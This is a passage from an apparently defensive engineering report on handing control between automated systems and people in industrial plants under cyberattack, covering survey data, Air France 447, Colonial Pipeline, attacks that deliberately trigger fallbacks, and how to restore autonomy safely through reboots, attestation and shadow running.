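The two groups' answers differ partly because the questions differed. Leaders were asked about losing the office network, which would still leave a plant its central control system, while practitioners were asked to imagine losing that system as well. The 38% were counting on supervised conventional automation, and "temporarily" may mean less than 48 hours. A leader and an engineer at the same plant could therefore both be right. The sample of leaders was also smaller, and SANS advises caution with it. Still, leaders had tested little of what they believed, and Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey report, warned that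 "an untested assumption is not a capability." Only 14% reported routine technical validation, such as searching for intruders or staging safe mock attacks, and 43% called that work ad hoc or said it lacked major elements.

The 40% who did not know are at least as worrying as the low figure for full capability, because an operator who doesn't know whether a plant can run by hand cannot safely plan on it. In an earlier survey, from 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two figures come from different questions, and reduced operation is easier than full manual production. But even an organisation that has rehearsed its plan may not know whether the plan would work for two days.

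Two days is also a short test. In a survey SANS published in 2025, almost 20% of facilities took more than a month to recover fully from an incident. A plant might restart its main controls well before full recovery, but some would need to run by hand for weeks. The Australian isolation guidance recommends three months, though it does not require operators to do everything by hand.

The ability to run a system by hand often depends on a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. If the only two people who can run the tank by hand retire, the utility loses its fallback even though the pump still has a manual switch.

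### Air France flight 447

The loss of Air France 447 shows that a handover can fail even when qualified people are already at the controls. Two co-pilots were flying the A330 at 35,000 feet while the captain was on a rest break when ice blocked the airspeed tubes and the autopilot disconnected.

According to the French investigators' final report, one co-pilot immediately said he had the controls, then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The measured speed later fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

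The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute. Even during that minute, the crew had enough information to fly level, because the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on pitch and engine thrust, which pilots can read from instruments that don't depend on the blocked tubes. The crew also had immediate access to the controls, enough qualified people and some time. But neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at that altitude. The investigators also blamed the lack of a clear display of the airspeed inconsistencies, which the computers had detected but the pilots had to infer.

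It also became unclear which pilot was in control. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot switched priority to the other sidestick. The first took it back almost at once without saying so. The two sidesticks on an A330 do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

Ice, not tampering, caused this accident. An intruder would probably make the handover harder, because the false readings could last longer than a minute and could also affect the instruments the crew turned to next.

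### Handovers that stay incomplete

In 2010, a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was left incomplete at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US nuclear plant. Reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and both power and coolant pressure became excessive. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, use this incident to argue that the handover itself is a major hazard of automation. During a handover, the operator and the controller may each leave the task to the other. On the tank, an operator might switch off the autonomous controller and forget to select a manual pumping rate, leaving the pump at its last rate.

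Mascherona and colleagues studied plants where people share control with the machine or supervise it. They applied a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how each control action could become unsafe, for example by coming too late or stopping too soon. Their list of possible failures includes these:

- The machine asks a person to take over too late, when the process is already in a critical phase.
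- The machine stops monitoring for danger before the person has finished taking over.
- The person takes over without knowing the current state of the plant.
- The person starts the takeover but does not complete it.
- The person returns control to the machine while the reasons for the takeover are still present.
- The machine does not take over from a person who has become incapacitated.

They conclude that the essential test for high levels of automation is whether control can pass between the machine and a person, in either direction, at acceptable risk. The list comes from reasoning about a generic plant rather than from counting incidents, so designers can use it to see what to prevent but not which failure is most likely. It covers faults and human error but not attacks. If an intruder is in the system, the machine's request for a person to take over may never reach the control room,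 because it travels over a path the intruder controls.

### Designing the handover

An explicit transfer with an acknowledgement would prevent several of these failures. On the tank, it could work like this:

1. The two floats take control of the pump at once, and the system tells the operator why, and which signals are suspect.
2. A worker goes to the tank, reads the glass tube and reports the level by telephone. This shows that the worker knows the real state of the tank.
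3. The worker sets a pumping rate on the local panel, then turns a key that disconnects the autonomous controller and gives the panel control.
4. A lamp on the same electrical contact as the key shows that the panel now has control.

The floats keep running the pump until the worker turns the key, so the tank still has a working controller if the handover isn't finished. If nobody responds to the request within, say, ten minutes, the system calls someone else. The worker has to acknowledge the handover with a physical key because an intruder could forge a click on a screen. After the worker takes over, the upper float can still cut the power, which protects the tank if the worker becomes ill or falls asleep.

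The operator also needs to know which readings to distrust. A general warning of a cyberattack doesn't identify them, and after such a warning the operator in IFE's pilot study doubted information from elsewhere in the plant. A useful display would group signals by the path they share. It might show that the level sensor and the outflow meter have been suspect since 14:02 because both use the same radio link, and that the upper float uses a separate wire. The program that decides the controller's authority already has this information. The display should run on separate hardware, or the intruder could mark the false readings as trustworthy.

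Drills have to include the people who would do the work. According to leaders who answered the 2026 SANS survey, company IT security staff were required participants in 83% of tabletop exercises on industrial incidents, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators were required in only 58%. SANS recommends holding these exercises every quarter and having engineers help design them. A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who should drive to the tank, but not that the pump's switch has rusted. Staff also need to run real equipment by hand from time to time, at a quiet hour and with the automatic protection still active.

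Organisations that test their resilience plans at least once a year and include OT in their business continuity plans are more optimistic about recovery. Zorz reports that 46% of them expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, so the gap could reflect greater confidence rather than greater ability. It could also arise because better-funded organisations test more and recover faster.

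Drills cannot make people fast enough for every plant. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the trouble developed in about 40 seconds, less than the interval between the tank's readings. There, the automatic fallback has to act first, and people should take over only once the plant is stable. Air France 447 might also have survived if the automation had held pitch and thrust for a minute instead of handing over at once, because the aircraft had been flying level and the airspeed readings soon recovered. That fallback would have needed only signals unaffected by the ice.

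### Is manual control the safest fallback?

Safety planners often treat people as the last line of defence. NIST's guide lists fully manual operation as the last of its degraded modes, and the agencies' principles for AI accept manual control as a failsafe. This makes sense because people can improvise and can notice things that no detector was designed to find, as the operator in the Halden pilot did. Intruders also cannot log in to manual equipment such as a handwheel. The Ukrainian crews restored power when the control room's computers could not.

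Mascherona and colleagues are more doubtful. They say the nuclear industry's conservatism has kept people as the fallback, "the big red button", even though transferring control to a person is itself highly risky. The SANS figures add a practical objection: only 15% of practitioners consider the fallback fully capable of lasting two days, so at most plants it is unproven. Local operation also requires adequate instruments, access, staff, practice and time, and each can fail separately. If each is independently adequate on 90% of occasions, all five are adequate together on only 59%.

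The two sides are partly discussing different arrangements. The case for human control is strongest when people work on site with slow equipment that has few controls, such as a breaker or a water tank. The accidents that count against it happened in fast systems, where people had to take over within seconds. Neither kind of evidence supports relying on manual commands sent through computers that an intruder may control, and this arrangement deserves the least trust during an attack.

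Supervised conventional automation is usually the better first step because it doesn't require operators to react quickly or pay constant attention. Local operation should be available as a backup in case the simple controller also fails. A utility can test both by controlling the tank with its floats for a week, then by hand for two days, while its most experienced operator is away.

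## False alarms and attacks that aim to trigger the fallback

If a control system gives up authority whenever its inputs seem unreliable, anyone who can make them seem unreliable can disable it. This is the most serious objection to the rule. Better detection does not solve the problem, because an intruder who wants to set off the alarm does not have to hide, and a crude forgery works better for this purpose than a subtle one.

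### Attacks that need only an alarm

*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes attacks that trigger a drone's fallback. Some drones hover when they briefly lose their radio link, so an attacker who jams the link can hold one in place and then destroy or capture it. If a military drone is designed to destroy itself when captured, an attacker could make it do so with false sensor readings that imitate a capture.

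Sometimes an attacker does not have to interfere with a signal. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), researchers placed obstacles in a driving simulator to exploit overcautious planning in self-driving software. On a narrow single-lane road, they could bring a vehicle to an emergency stop, or stop it permanently, without altering its sensors or code.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) offers a simple way to estimate the damage. It concerns neural networks that hand over to a fallback when they cannot guarantee their own output. If a is the share of cases that go to the fallback, the average usefulness of the whole system is

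u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback.

Suppose the tank scores 1 under its autonomous controller and 0.9 under the two floats, which keep customers supplied but run the pump on more expensive electricity. An intruder who triggers the fallback all day raises a to 1, which lowers the score only to 0.9. If the fallback stopped the pump instead, the score would fall to 0 once the tank was empty. A good fallback therefore limits the average damage from these attacks, however often they succeed.

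A fallback that relies on people can also become overloaded. At the tank's higher chi-square threshold, the detector raises 1.44 false alarms a day. If a utility with ten such tanks sent a worker to check every alarm, it would need about 14 trips a day even without an attack. If an intruder set off all ten alarms at once, most of the tanks would have to wait for a worker.

### When a downgrade is worth its cost

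Let p be the probability of an attack, C the cost of a needless downgrade, and L the loss that a justified downgrade avoids. Downgrading is worthwhile on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If L is 99 times C, the system should downgrade when the probability of an attack exceeds 1%. C includes any legitimate work the downgrade delays, such as the 4.1% of legitimate actions that GATE-DT delayed.

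The required probability varies widely between responses. Suppose an overflow would do $9,900 of damage, and each of these steps would prevent it:

| Step | Cost if needless | Probability of attack required |
|---|---|---|
| Cap pumping at 0.02 cubic metres a second for ten minutes | $1 | 0.01% |
| Run the tank on its floats until a worker has inspected it | $100 | 1% |
| Disconnect the whole utility from outside networks | $5,000 | 34% |

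### How much a single alarm proves

Suppose attackers strike the tank once in 1,000 days and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Over 1,000 days it will raise 0.9 true alarms on average and 1,440 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is real is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 1,440) ≈ 0.06%.

This is enough to justify the cap on pumping but neither of the other steps. Attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, even with a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

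Further evidence can quickly raise the probability that the alarm is real. With the alarm alone, the odds are 1 to 1,600. If a command also arrives with a wrong authentication tag, and such a tag is 100 times more likely during an attack than at other times, the odds become 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. That is high enough to justify switching to the floats.

The additional evidence has to be independent of the alarm. A second test on the same level reading would add little, because a newly connected street missing from the model could set off both tests.

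A detector with fewer false alarms helps in the same way. If the cumulative test also catches 90% of attacks but raises only one false alarm every ten days, a single alarm has a 0.9% chance of being real. If the wrong tag appears as well, the chance rises to about 47%, which is enough to justify even the $5,000 disconnection.

Weak evidence is therefore enough to justify steps that are reversible and cause little disruption. The system should take more disruptive steps only when other evidence corroborates the first or little time remains. With the water at 3 metres and the pump matching demand, L, the loss avoided by acting now rather than later, is close to zero, so the system can wait five minutes for more evidence. With the pump at full rate and the water near 4.46 metres, the last safe level for starting the response, another minute's delay could cause an overflow.

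*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) derives a related rule from the state of the plant instead of the probability of an attack. The system should switch to its safe mode when

xᵀMx > λ + (s₁ − s₀).

Here x is the plant's state, M measures how much future cost the safe mode would save in that state, λ is the cost of switching, and s₁ − s₀ is the cost of the reduced service. For the tank, if x is the height of the water above 3 metres, M is 10 and the right-hand side is 2.5, the system should switch at 3.5 metres. Like a fallback controller, this rule needs a level reading that the intruder cannot forge.

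### When the alarm is the attack

If some intruders only want to trigger the downgrade, the decision to downgrade should depend on the probability of an attack that the downgrade would stop. Suppose the evidence implies a 6% probability of an attack, but nine in ten intruders are trying to trigger the downgrade. The probability of an attack that it would stop is then only 0.6%, below the 1% needed to justify switching to the floats.

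Operators cannot know this proportion, and attackers can change it. If operators learned to ignore the alarms, an intruder could switch from causing false alarms to flooding tanks. *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (2019), which discusses software that changes its own access rules, suggests two responses to attackers who keep triggering a defence: switching to a less disruptive one, or turning the automatic response off for a while. The first is safer for a plant, because if the second became standard practice, an intruder could set off false alarms until the protection was turned off and then begin the real attack. A downgrade that causes little disruption avoids much of this problem, because operators can keep using it even when they suspect a trick.

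### Whether to investigate first

When time allows, the operator can look for more evidence before taking a costly step. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, measured how often this is worthwhile in a simulated chemical plant. In the main example, a group of sensor readings has frozen. Either the network link has failed, and repairing it takes about 40 minutes, or the module that digitises the readings has frozen, and replacing it takes about an hour. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault has occurred, but meanwhile the plant may be drifting towards a shutdown.

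The study simulated every available action from the same moment under each of the two causes, then weighted the outcomes by how likely each cause was. Gathering evidence was the best choice in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions. In a set with more high-stakes cases, the figure was 23.0%, rising to 33.1% when the plant had no backup channel for its readings. Otherwise, the best choice was another action, such as making a repair, switching channels, waiting or calling for help.

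The higher figure without a backup supports having a fallback ready that causes little disruption, since an operator who can switch to another source of readings has less need to know the cause first. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani scored the actions using only the cause that had actually occurred, gathering evidence came out best in just 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions. Judging operators by what investigators learned afterwards can therefore make a sensible check look like wasted time.

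These were faults rather than attacks, and the calculation assumes that nobody forges or suppresses the evidence. An intruder could plant misleading evidence to keep the operator investigating until it was too late. The operator should therefore set a deadline for the investigation and take the protective step if the investigation is still unresolved by then.

### An agent that decides when to reboot a live process

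In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a program to make such decisions automatically. They built a software replica of a small industrial network containing office computers, three supervisory machines, two controllers and two water tanks. A simulated attacker started in the office network and tried to reach the tanks.

Every 30 seconds the program, or agent, receives six packet counts but no water levels. One count covers traffic between the network's segments, three cover traffic between the supervisory machines and the office network, and two cover traffic between the controllers and the supervisory machines. The agent can reset one supervisory machine, one tank process or everything at once, or it can take no action. A reset reboots the target, renews its passwords and changes its network address, which can briefly interrupt operations.

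The researchers set a penalty of 2 points for resetting a supervisory machine, 3 for resetting a tank process, and 12 for resetting everything. A tank process under the attacker's control adds 10 points in every 30-second period.

The researchers recorded traffic for 14 days (40,000 periods) and used it to build a faster simulation, where the agent learned by trial and error in about an hour. The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them after every period. In 20 test runs on the replica against each of three kinds of attacker, its total penalty came close to that of an agent that could see the attacker's every move.

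In the simulation, the agent also beat a simple threshold rule that resets a component when the expected penalty for leaving it alone exceeds the penalty for resetting it. For a tank process, the rule resets when the probability of corruption, p, exceeds 30% (p × 10 > 3). The rule accounts for only one period, but a corrupted process keeps incurring a 10-point penalty every 30 seconds, which may explain part of the agent's advantage.

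The results show that packet counts can be enough to choose good responses on this network, but not that the agent is ready for a real plant. Le and Stadler did not test it on other networks and left operational safety for future work. The penalty for resetting a tank process is 3 points whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the best version of the agent also relies on a model of how its attacker behaves, which a real operator would not have.

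Attacks were also far more common in training than they would be in a plant. Every training run represented 50 minutes and included an attacker. If a plant were attacked once in 1,000 days, there would be nearly 29,000 such intervals for each attack, so an agent trained this way might reset equipment much too readily. None of the three attackers tried to provoke resets. Since the agent receives only packet counts, an intruder might be able to provoke them by sending traffic that resembles tampering, and the resets would interrupt the plant's operation.

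### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel the US East Coast uses. In May 2021 the company shut down the whole pipeline after criminals attacked its office computers with ransomware, which encrypts files so the attackers can demand payment for the key. *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs* (Blount, 2021) contains the chief executive's account.

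Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The control centre's supervisor ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. They did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and they wanted to keep it out of the OT network if it had not already got in.

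In an advisory during the incident, the FBI and CISA wrote that there was no indication that the attackers had moved into the OT systems. The company had disconnected some of these systems itself as a precaution. The halt therefore interrupted the fuel supply far more than anything the attackers are known to have done to the pipeline's controls.

Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May. The pipeline can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so about 550 million gallons would normally have flowed in five and a half days, although staff moved some fuel under manual operation. Drivers on the East Coast faced shortages and panic-buying. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the US Justice Department recovered, as Fortune (2021) reported.

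Blount defended the shutdown as "absolutely the right decision". His company had an obvious interest in that view, but the later finding about the OT systems does not prove him wrong, because the staff did not have it at 5:55 that morning. The ransom note was much stronger evidence of an intrusion than a single residual alarm, but it gave little evidence of whether the intruders could move the pipeline's equipment, and the case for a shutdown depended on how likely that was.

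The shutdown was also hard to reverse. Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but restoring full service took days. Staff had to check the computer systems for malware, drive more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line, and collect readings by hand while they could not monitor the OT network. Cutting the connections between the office and OT networks while local staff kept the fuel moving might have been a less disruptive first step, but it would have required a tested way of running the pipeline without its central systems.

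The federal pipeline regulator later alleged that Colonial had failed to plan adequately for manual shutdown and restart, and that this contributed to the national effects of the outage. Luczak, in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*, reports that the regulator proposed a penalty of $986,400 over the company's control-room procedures. These are allegations, but they suggest that the same precaution would have disrupted the public less if Colonial had had a better fallback.

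### Jamming and the enemy's sanctuary

A military enemy may gain more from triggering a downgrade than a criminal would. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli considers an autonomous weapon that loses permission to attack when its sensors or communications degrade. An enemy who knew this could jam the weapon continuously to create a sanctuary where it is not permitted to fire.

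Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming, because the weapon would still have poor evidence and could fire based on it. He proposes that designers decide before the mission on a useful minimum set of permissions that the weapon keeps when jammed. It would generally lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence had failed. For example, it might lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe, follow a target, pass on data or return to a designated area. It might still attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agreed.

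This answers the objection only if engineers have designed that minimum and tested it under jamming. A weapon that relies on satellite navigation to return to base cannot return when the enemy jams the signal, even if it is still permitted to. A drone that is only permitted to hover is easy to capture. Engineers therefore have to block each signal, alone and in combination, and check what the system can still do. US Defense Department procedures already call for tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but Oktenli gives no results for the minimum he proposes.

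Even a well-tested minimum does not remove the sanctuary completely. If the weapon can follow a target but not fire, the target is safe from that weapon, though perhaps not from a crewed unit that receives its data. Oktenli accepts this loss because the alternative is to use force based on evidence the enemy may have tampered with. His argument is more convincing for attacks that could kill civilians than for a purely defensive weapon, where failing to fire may also lead to deaths. Brief bursts of jamming could also switch permissions on and off repeatedly, so the rules for restoring authority have to prevent this.

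Most plants have an easier choice, because the minimum service they keep in fallback can include nearly everything customers need. If an intruder jams the tank's radio link all week, the tank has to run on its floats, but customers still have water. The utility can test this by disconnecting the radio and forging the level reading while staff watch the real level through the glass tube.

### When the fallback is the weaker controller

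A forced transfer can also be the first stage of a larger attack. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys threats to four-legged robots that people steer remotely, sometimes through a virtual-reality headset. An attacker might manipulate the headset's display to make the operator dizzy. A system that detected this could transfer control to the robot's own software, which may be less capable than the operator. An attacker could therefore trigger the transfer deliberately to remove the operator and exploit the weaker controller.

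Sabouri therefore wants transfers to be gradual and reversible, to keep the robot balanced, and to be hard for an attacker to trigger. Sabouri warns that such an attack is possible but does not report one. Methods for such transfers are still at an early stage. The danger of a badly chosen fallback is more familiar. For example, an emergency stop can make a robot fall if it is climbing stairs.

False alarms could cause the same harm without an attacker. The survey proposes that an intrusion detector for these robots should raise false alarms in fewer than 1% of gait phases on changing terrain. At two strides a second and two phases per stride, a detector at that limit would raise a false alarm about every 25 seconds. That rate might be acceptable for triggering a quick check, but not for transferring control.

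Unlike the autonomous controller, the tank's floats cannot raise the water level before a peak in demand. Suppose firefighters and customers together are about to draw 0.06 cubic metres a second for an hour. Even with the pump at full rate, the level will fall by 3.6 metres. If the autonomous controller predicts the peak and fills the tank to 4.5 metres beforehand, 0.9 metres will remain at the end. If an intruder triggers the fallback first, the level may be only 2.5 metres when the peak begins, in which case the tank will run dry after about 42 minutes.

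Raising the lower float from 2.5 to 3.8 metres would leave at least 20 centimetres of water at the end of the hour. But with the upper float still at 4 metres, the pump would start about 520 times on an ordinary day instead of 70, and its motor would wear out sooner. The utility could instead install a second pump that starts automatically when the level falls below 2 metres.

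## Giving autonomy back

One clean reading is not enough to justify restoring a system's authority, even though one suspicious reading can be enough to justify a small cut. The intruder may have paused rather than left, and restoring autonomy would then give them control of the plant again.

Operators therefore need stronger evidence to restart than to stop. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which discusses groups of cooperating AI agents, points out that evidence can be good enough for a narrow emergency stop but too thin to authorise a restart, in which case the restriction should stay. Burak Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute gives a similar rule for autonomous weapons: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." In Oktenli's example, a munition that circles an area before attacking loses its data link and satellite navigation, and correctly gives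 up permission to attack. It then receives one clean position update. If that were enough to restore permission, an enemy could influence when the weapon may fire by switching the interference on and off.

### What a run of clean readings proves

Suppose a detector misses an attack on half of all readings. If the system restores authority after one clean reading, it will do so too early in half the cases where the attack is still going on. If it waits for ten clean readings in a row, the figure falls to

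0.5¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

This holds only if the misses are independent, and an intruder can prevent that by staying quiet. Suppose one intruder in ten stops forging data after the downgrade and waits. The probability that a continuing intrusion produces n clean readings in a row is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ.

After ten readings this is 10.1%, and after a hundred it is still 10%. More waiting cannot reduce it further, so the operator needs other kinds of evidence. After strong signs of an intrusion, a sequence that combines official guidance with research on restarts and integrity checks could look like this:

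1. Remove the cause.
2. Restart or rebuild the equipment from known-good copies.
3. Verify programs, settings and keys.
4. Check the sensors against independent physical measurements.
5. Run the autonomous controller in shadow, recording its proposals without carrying them out.
6. Reopen the closed interfaces one at a time.
7. Restore one authority level at a time.

A weak alarm does not need all this. The tank's ten-minute cap on pumping can end automatically, because it costs little to impose again.

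### Removing the cause

*Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes three simulated attacks in a small manufacturing laboratory. In one, an intruder with a stolen password switches a conveyor to the wrong product while the factory runs unattended. The next shift finds parts all over the floor, selects the right product and restarts the line. Staff do this three days running, and the fault returns each time. Management wrongly reprimands an operator for carelessness.

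The team catches the intruder only after setting an alert for any connection to the conveyor's controller and staying to watch during the unattended hours. They isolate the equipment, trace the changes to an employee's account and disable the account. The employee had used the same password for a personal email account that had been compromised.

There may be other ways in even after one has been found. In another scenario from the guide, the team concludes that the intruder has gone because network traffic looks normal and there are no unexpected logins. An intruder who was waiting would leave the same evidence, so the later steps have to work even if the intruder is still there.

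### Restarting from a clean copy

Restarting a computer removes whatever an intruder has changed in its working memory. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*. A separate hardware timer restarts the control computer, which loads its original software from read-only storage. While the network and other outside connections are still off, a simple safety controller stabilises the plant. The computer then calculates how soon an intruder with full control could make the plant impossible to save, and sets the timer to go off before then. The timer accepts only one setting per cycle, so an intruder who arrives later cannot postpone the restart.

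If a restart stops the tank's pump, the next one must begin before the water reaches 4.70 metres, the limit worked out earlier for a tank whose customers draw no water. Full pumping in that case raises the level by 0.30 metres a minute, so with the water at level h, the longest safe interval in minutes is

(4.70 − h) / 0.30,

which is 5 minutes 40 seconds at 3 metres and 2 minutes 20 seconds at 4 metres.

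Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and a simulated warehouse heating system. Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, in *Runtime System Support for CPS Software Rejuvenation*, likewise report that periodically restoring a clean copy has protected systems in experiments against attacks on running code and data. The main drawback is the time without a working controller. According to CySER's 2023 seminar presentation *Platform Reboot as a CPS Security Measure*, long restarts do not suit fast-moving systems, and the method needs special hardware. Abdi and colleagues also built a version that does its safety calculation in a protected part of the processor, without restarting, which increased the region in which the helicopter could manoeuvre by 234%.

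A restart does not repair the weakness that let the intruder in, so the same attack can succeed again minutes later. The method protects the plant by limiting how long each attack lasts, but it does not show that autonomy is safe to restore. It also assumes that the stored software is clean and that nobody is spoofing the sensors from outside. If the tank's level sensor reads 3 metres when the water is at 4.5 metres, the timer will allow 5 minutes 40 seconds when only 40 seconds are safe.

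### When the clean copy is not clean

Malicious code can also survive a restart. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive to US federal agencies, described attackers who had altered the read-only memory of Cisco firewalls so that their access survived reboots and software upgrades. Secure Boot, a feature of the newer Firepower family, would have detected this change. But in April 2026, Cisco warned that the attackers could also persist in the operating system underlying Firepower devices. This implant survived the upgrades released in September 2025, as well as ordinary shutdown and reboot commands. Pulling out the power cord cleared it, but cutting the power can corrupt the device's disk, so Cisco recommended completely reinstalling the software instead.

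Replacing the equipment is safer still. U.S. Cyber Command's *Advanced Cyber Industrial Control System Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2018) recommends using new devices to avoid contamination and preserve the old ones as evidence, with reinstalling trusted software as the second choice. But a new device will be compromised as soon as someone loads a corrupted program onto it.

Backups can contain the intruder's changes too. If the tank's utility keeps daily backups for 14 days and the intruder arrived 30 days ago, every copy may be corrupt. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that ordinary backups may no longer be trustworthy after an attack, and in its *CI Fortify* guidance it asks operators to keep tested, known-good copies offline. In the NIST conveyor scenario, the team reinstalls the program from storage that nobody can overwrite. This prevents later tampering, but it doesn't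 help if the program was already corrupt when someone saved it.

### Checking programs, settings and keys

Engineers can check a program by computing its checksum, a short number that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with a trusted copy's. In the conveyor scenario, this check would have passed throughout the attack because the intruder changed only a setting that selected the product, using a value the program accepted as valid. Engineers therefore also have to compare the settings with a written record, which for the tank would include the target level and the alarm limits. U.S. Cyber Command asks staff to confirm each controller's set points and configuration files, then test the controller under local control before reconnecting it.

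Keys and passwords need replacing even if they look unchanged. An intruder who took over the tank's controller could have copied the secret key that authenticates commands to the pump. If the utility rebuilds the controller but keeps the key, the pump will still accept the intruder's commands. After a confirmed compromise of one of its firewalls, Cisco similarly advises owners to distrust every part of the configuration and generate new keys and certificates.

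Somebody should also check that the repairs were made. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* reports that several organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum safe version.

### Asking a device to prove what it runs

A utility with many sites cannot send an engineer to inspect every controller. Remote attestation lets a device prove over a network what software it is running. In a simple version, the utility's computer sends a fresh random number N, and the device answers with

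MAC(K, N, H),

where H is a checksum of its software and K is a key that protected hardware keeps from ordinary programs. The utility computes the answer it expects and compares the two. Because N is new each time, an intruder cannot replay an old answer.

A correct answer to an attestation check shows only that the device had the right software at that moment. *ESAU* (2026), a design for networks of small devices, considers an attacker who restores the correct software for each check and misbehaves the rest of the time. Its checks run every 30 to 60 minutes, while Keylime, another attestation system, checks every 2 seconds by default. An intruder could make the tank overflow between two half-hourly checks. More frequent checks shorten this gap but leave less computing time for control.

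When devices are checked one after another, malware could escape detection by moving from a device not yet checked to one that has just passed. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) therefore aims to have all the devices perform their checks at the same time. An intruder might also block a report that would expose the intrusion, rather than forge one. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for industrial controllers, uses numbered reports and signed checkpoints so that missing reports are detected within a fixed time.

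The maximum acceptable age of an attestation result depends on the plant. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) derives the time allowed for a decision from the system's physical state, and checks whether the attestation result is still valid when the decision relies on it. On the tank, a three-minute-old result might be recent enough at 3 metres but too old at 4 metres.

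Even a perfect attestation shows only that the device runs the expected software. If the supplier's own update contained malicious code, as in the Sunburst attack, the checksum would match. Attestation also does not show whether the sensor readings are accurate.

### Measuring the plant independently

The next step is to compare each sensor's reading with a measurement that the intruder cannot reach. At the tank, this can be the level in the glass tube.

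One comparison is not enough, because a forged reading can be right at one water level and wrong at others. A reading frozen at 2.90 metres is correct whenever the water is at 2.90 metres. The two floats cycle the water between 2.5 and 4 metres about every 20 minutes, so a worker who stays for one cycle can check the whole normal range. The flow meters need a separate test. With the outlet closed, for example, pumping in 0.02 cubic metres a second should raise the level by 0.12 metres a minute.

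These measurements show that the sensor and its link were accurate during the visit. An intruder who knows the maintenance schedule could pass on true readings until the worker leaves. The utility can reduce this risk by making unannounced visits, or by leaving a separate pressure recorder on the tank for a week and comparing its data with the reported levels.

### Running the controller in shadow

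In shadow mode, the autonomous controller receives live data and computes commands while the fallback keeps operating the plant. *GATE-DT* has a similar level, A1, at which the AI agent may only advise.

Staff need something to check the controller's proposals against. For the tank, a program can flag every proposal that exceeds the pump's safety limit for the current tank level. If the controller is deterministic, the utility can also give the same data to a second copy, installed from a trusted source on separate hardware. Any difference between their proposals means their programs, settings or stored data differ. But if both copies read the same forged level, both will produce the same wrong proposal, so the sensor checks have to come first.

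If a trial of n independent proposals contains no bad ones, the true rate of bad proposals is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The tank's controller makes 1,440 proposals a day, so after one clean day the true rate could still be as high as about three a day. After 30 clean days, the limit falls to about one every ten days. This calculation covers only random errors. Malicious code that waits for a certain date, or until its commands take effect, will pass any shadow trial that ends before then.

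Shadow running also cannot show how the plant and the controller behave together. If the controller calls for filling the tank to 4.5 metres overnight but the upper float stops the pump at 4, nobody learns how well the controller would have handled the last half metre. Operators have to test that later by giving the controller limited authority while the floats still protect the tank.

### Reopening the connections

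U.S. Cyber Command prescribes an order for reconnecting equipment. Staff first recover every device in an isolated group, since one infected device could reinfect the rest. They then reconnect the devices in the group to each other, look for traces of the attack and monitor how the group behaves. They reconnect the group to the wider network only if it behaves normally and a security manager approves, and then they monitor it again.

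A factory can restart production before all its network connections are restored. In one of the NIST scenarios, the factory replaces a compromised operator screen and restarts its production line while still disconnected from the company network. Engineers, operators and security analysts watch the restart, and they reconnect the network after the forensic team has cleaned the affected workstations.

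Opening one path at a time helps staff find the source of any new trouble. If the utility that runs the tank restored its radio link, its office connection and its supplier's remote access on the same morning, an alarm at noon could have come from any of them. The utility could also let each path carry only readings at first, and commands later. Even if a path shows no sign of trouble, an intruder may still have access to it and not have used it yet.

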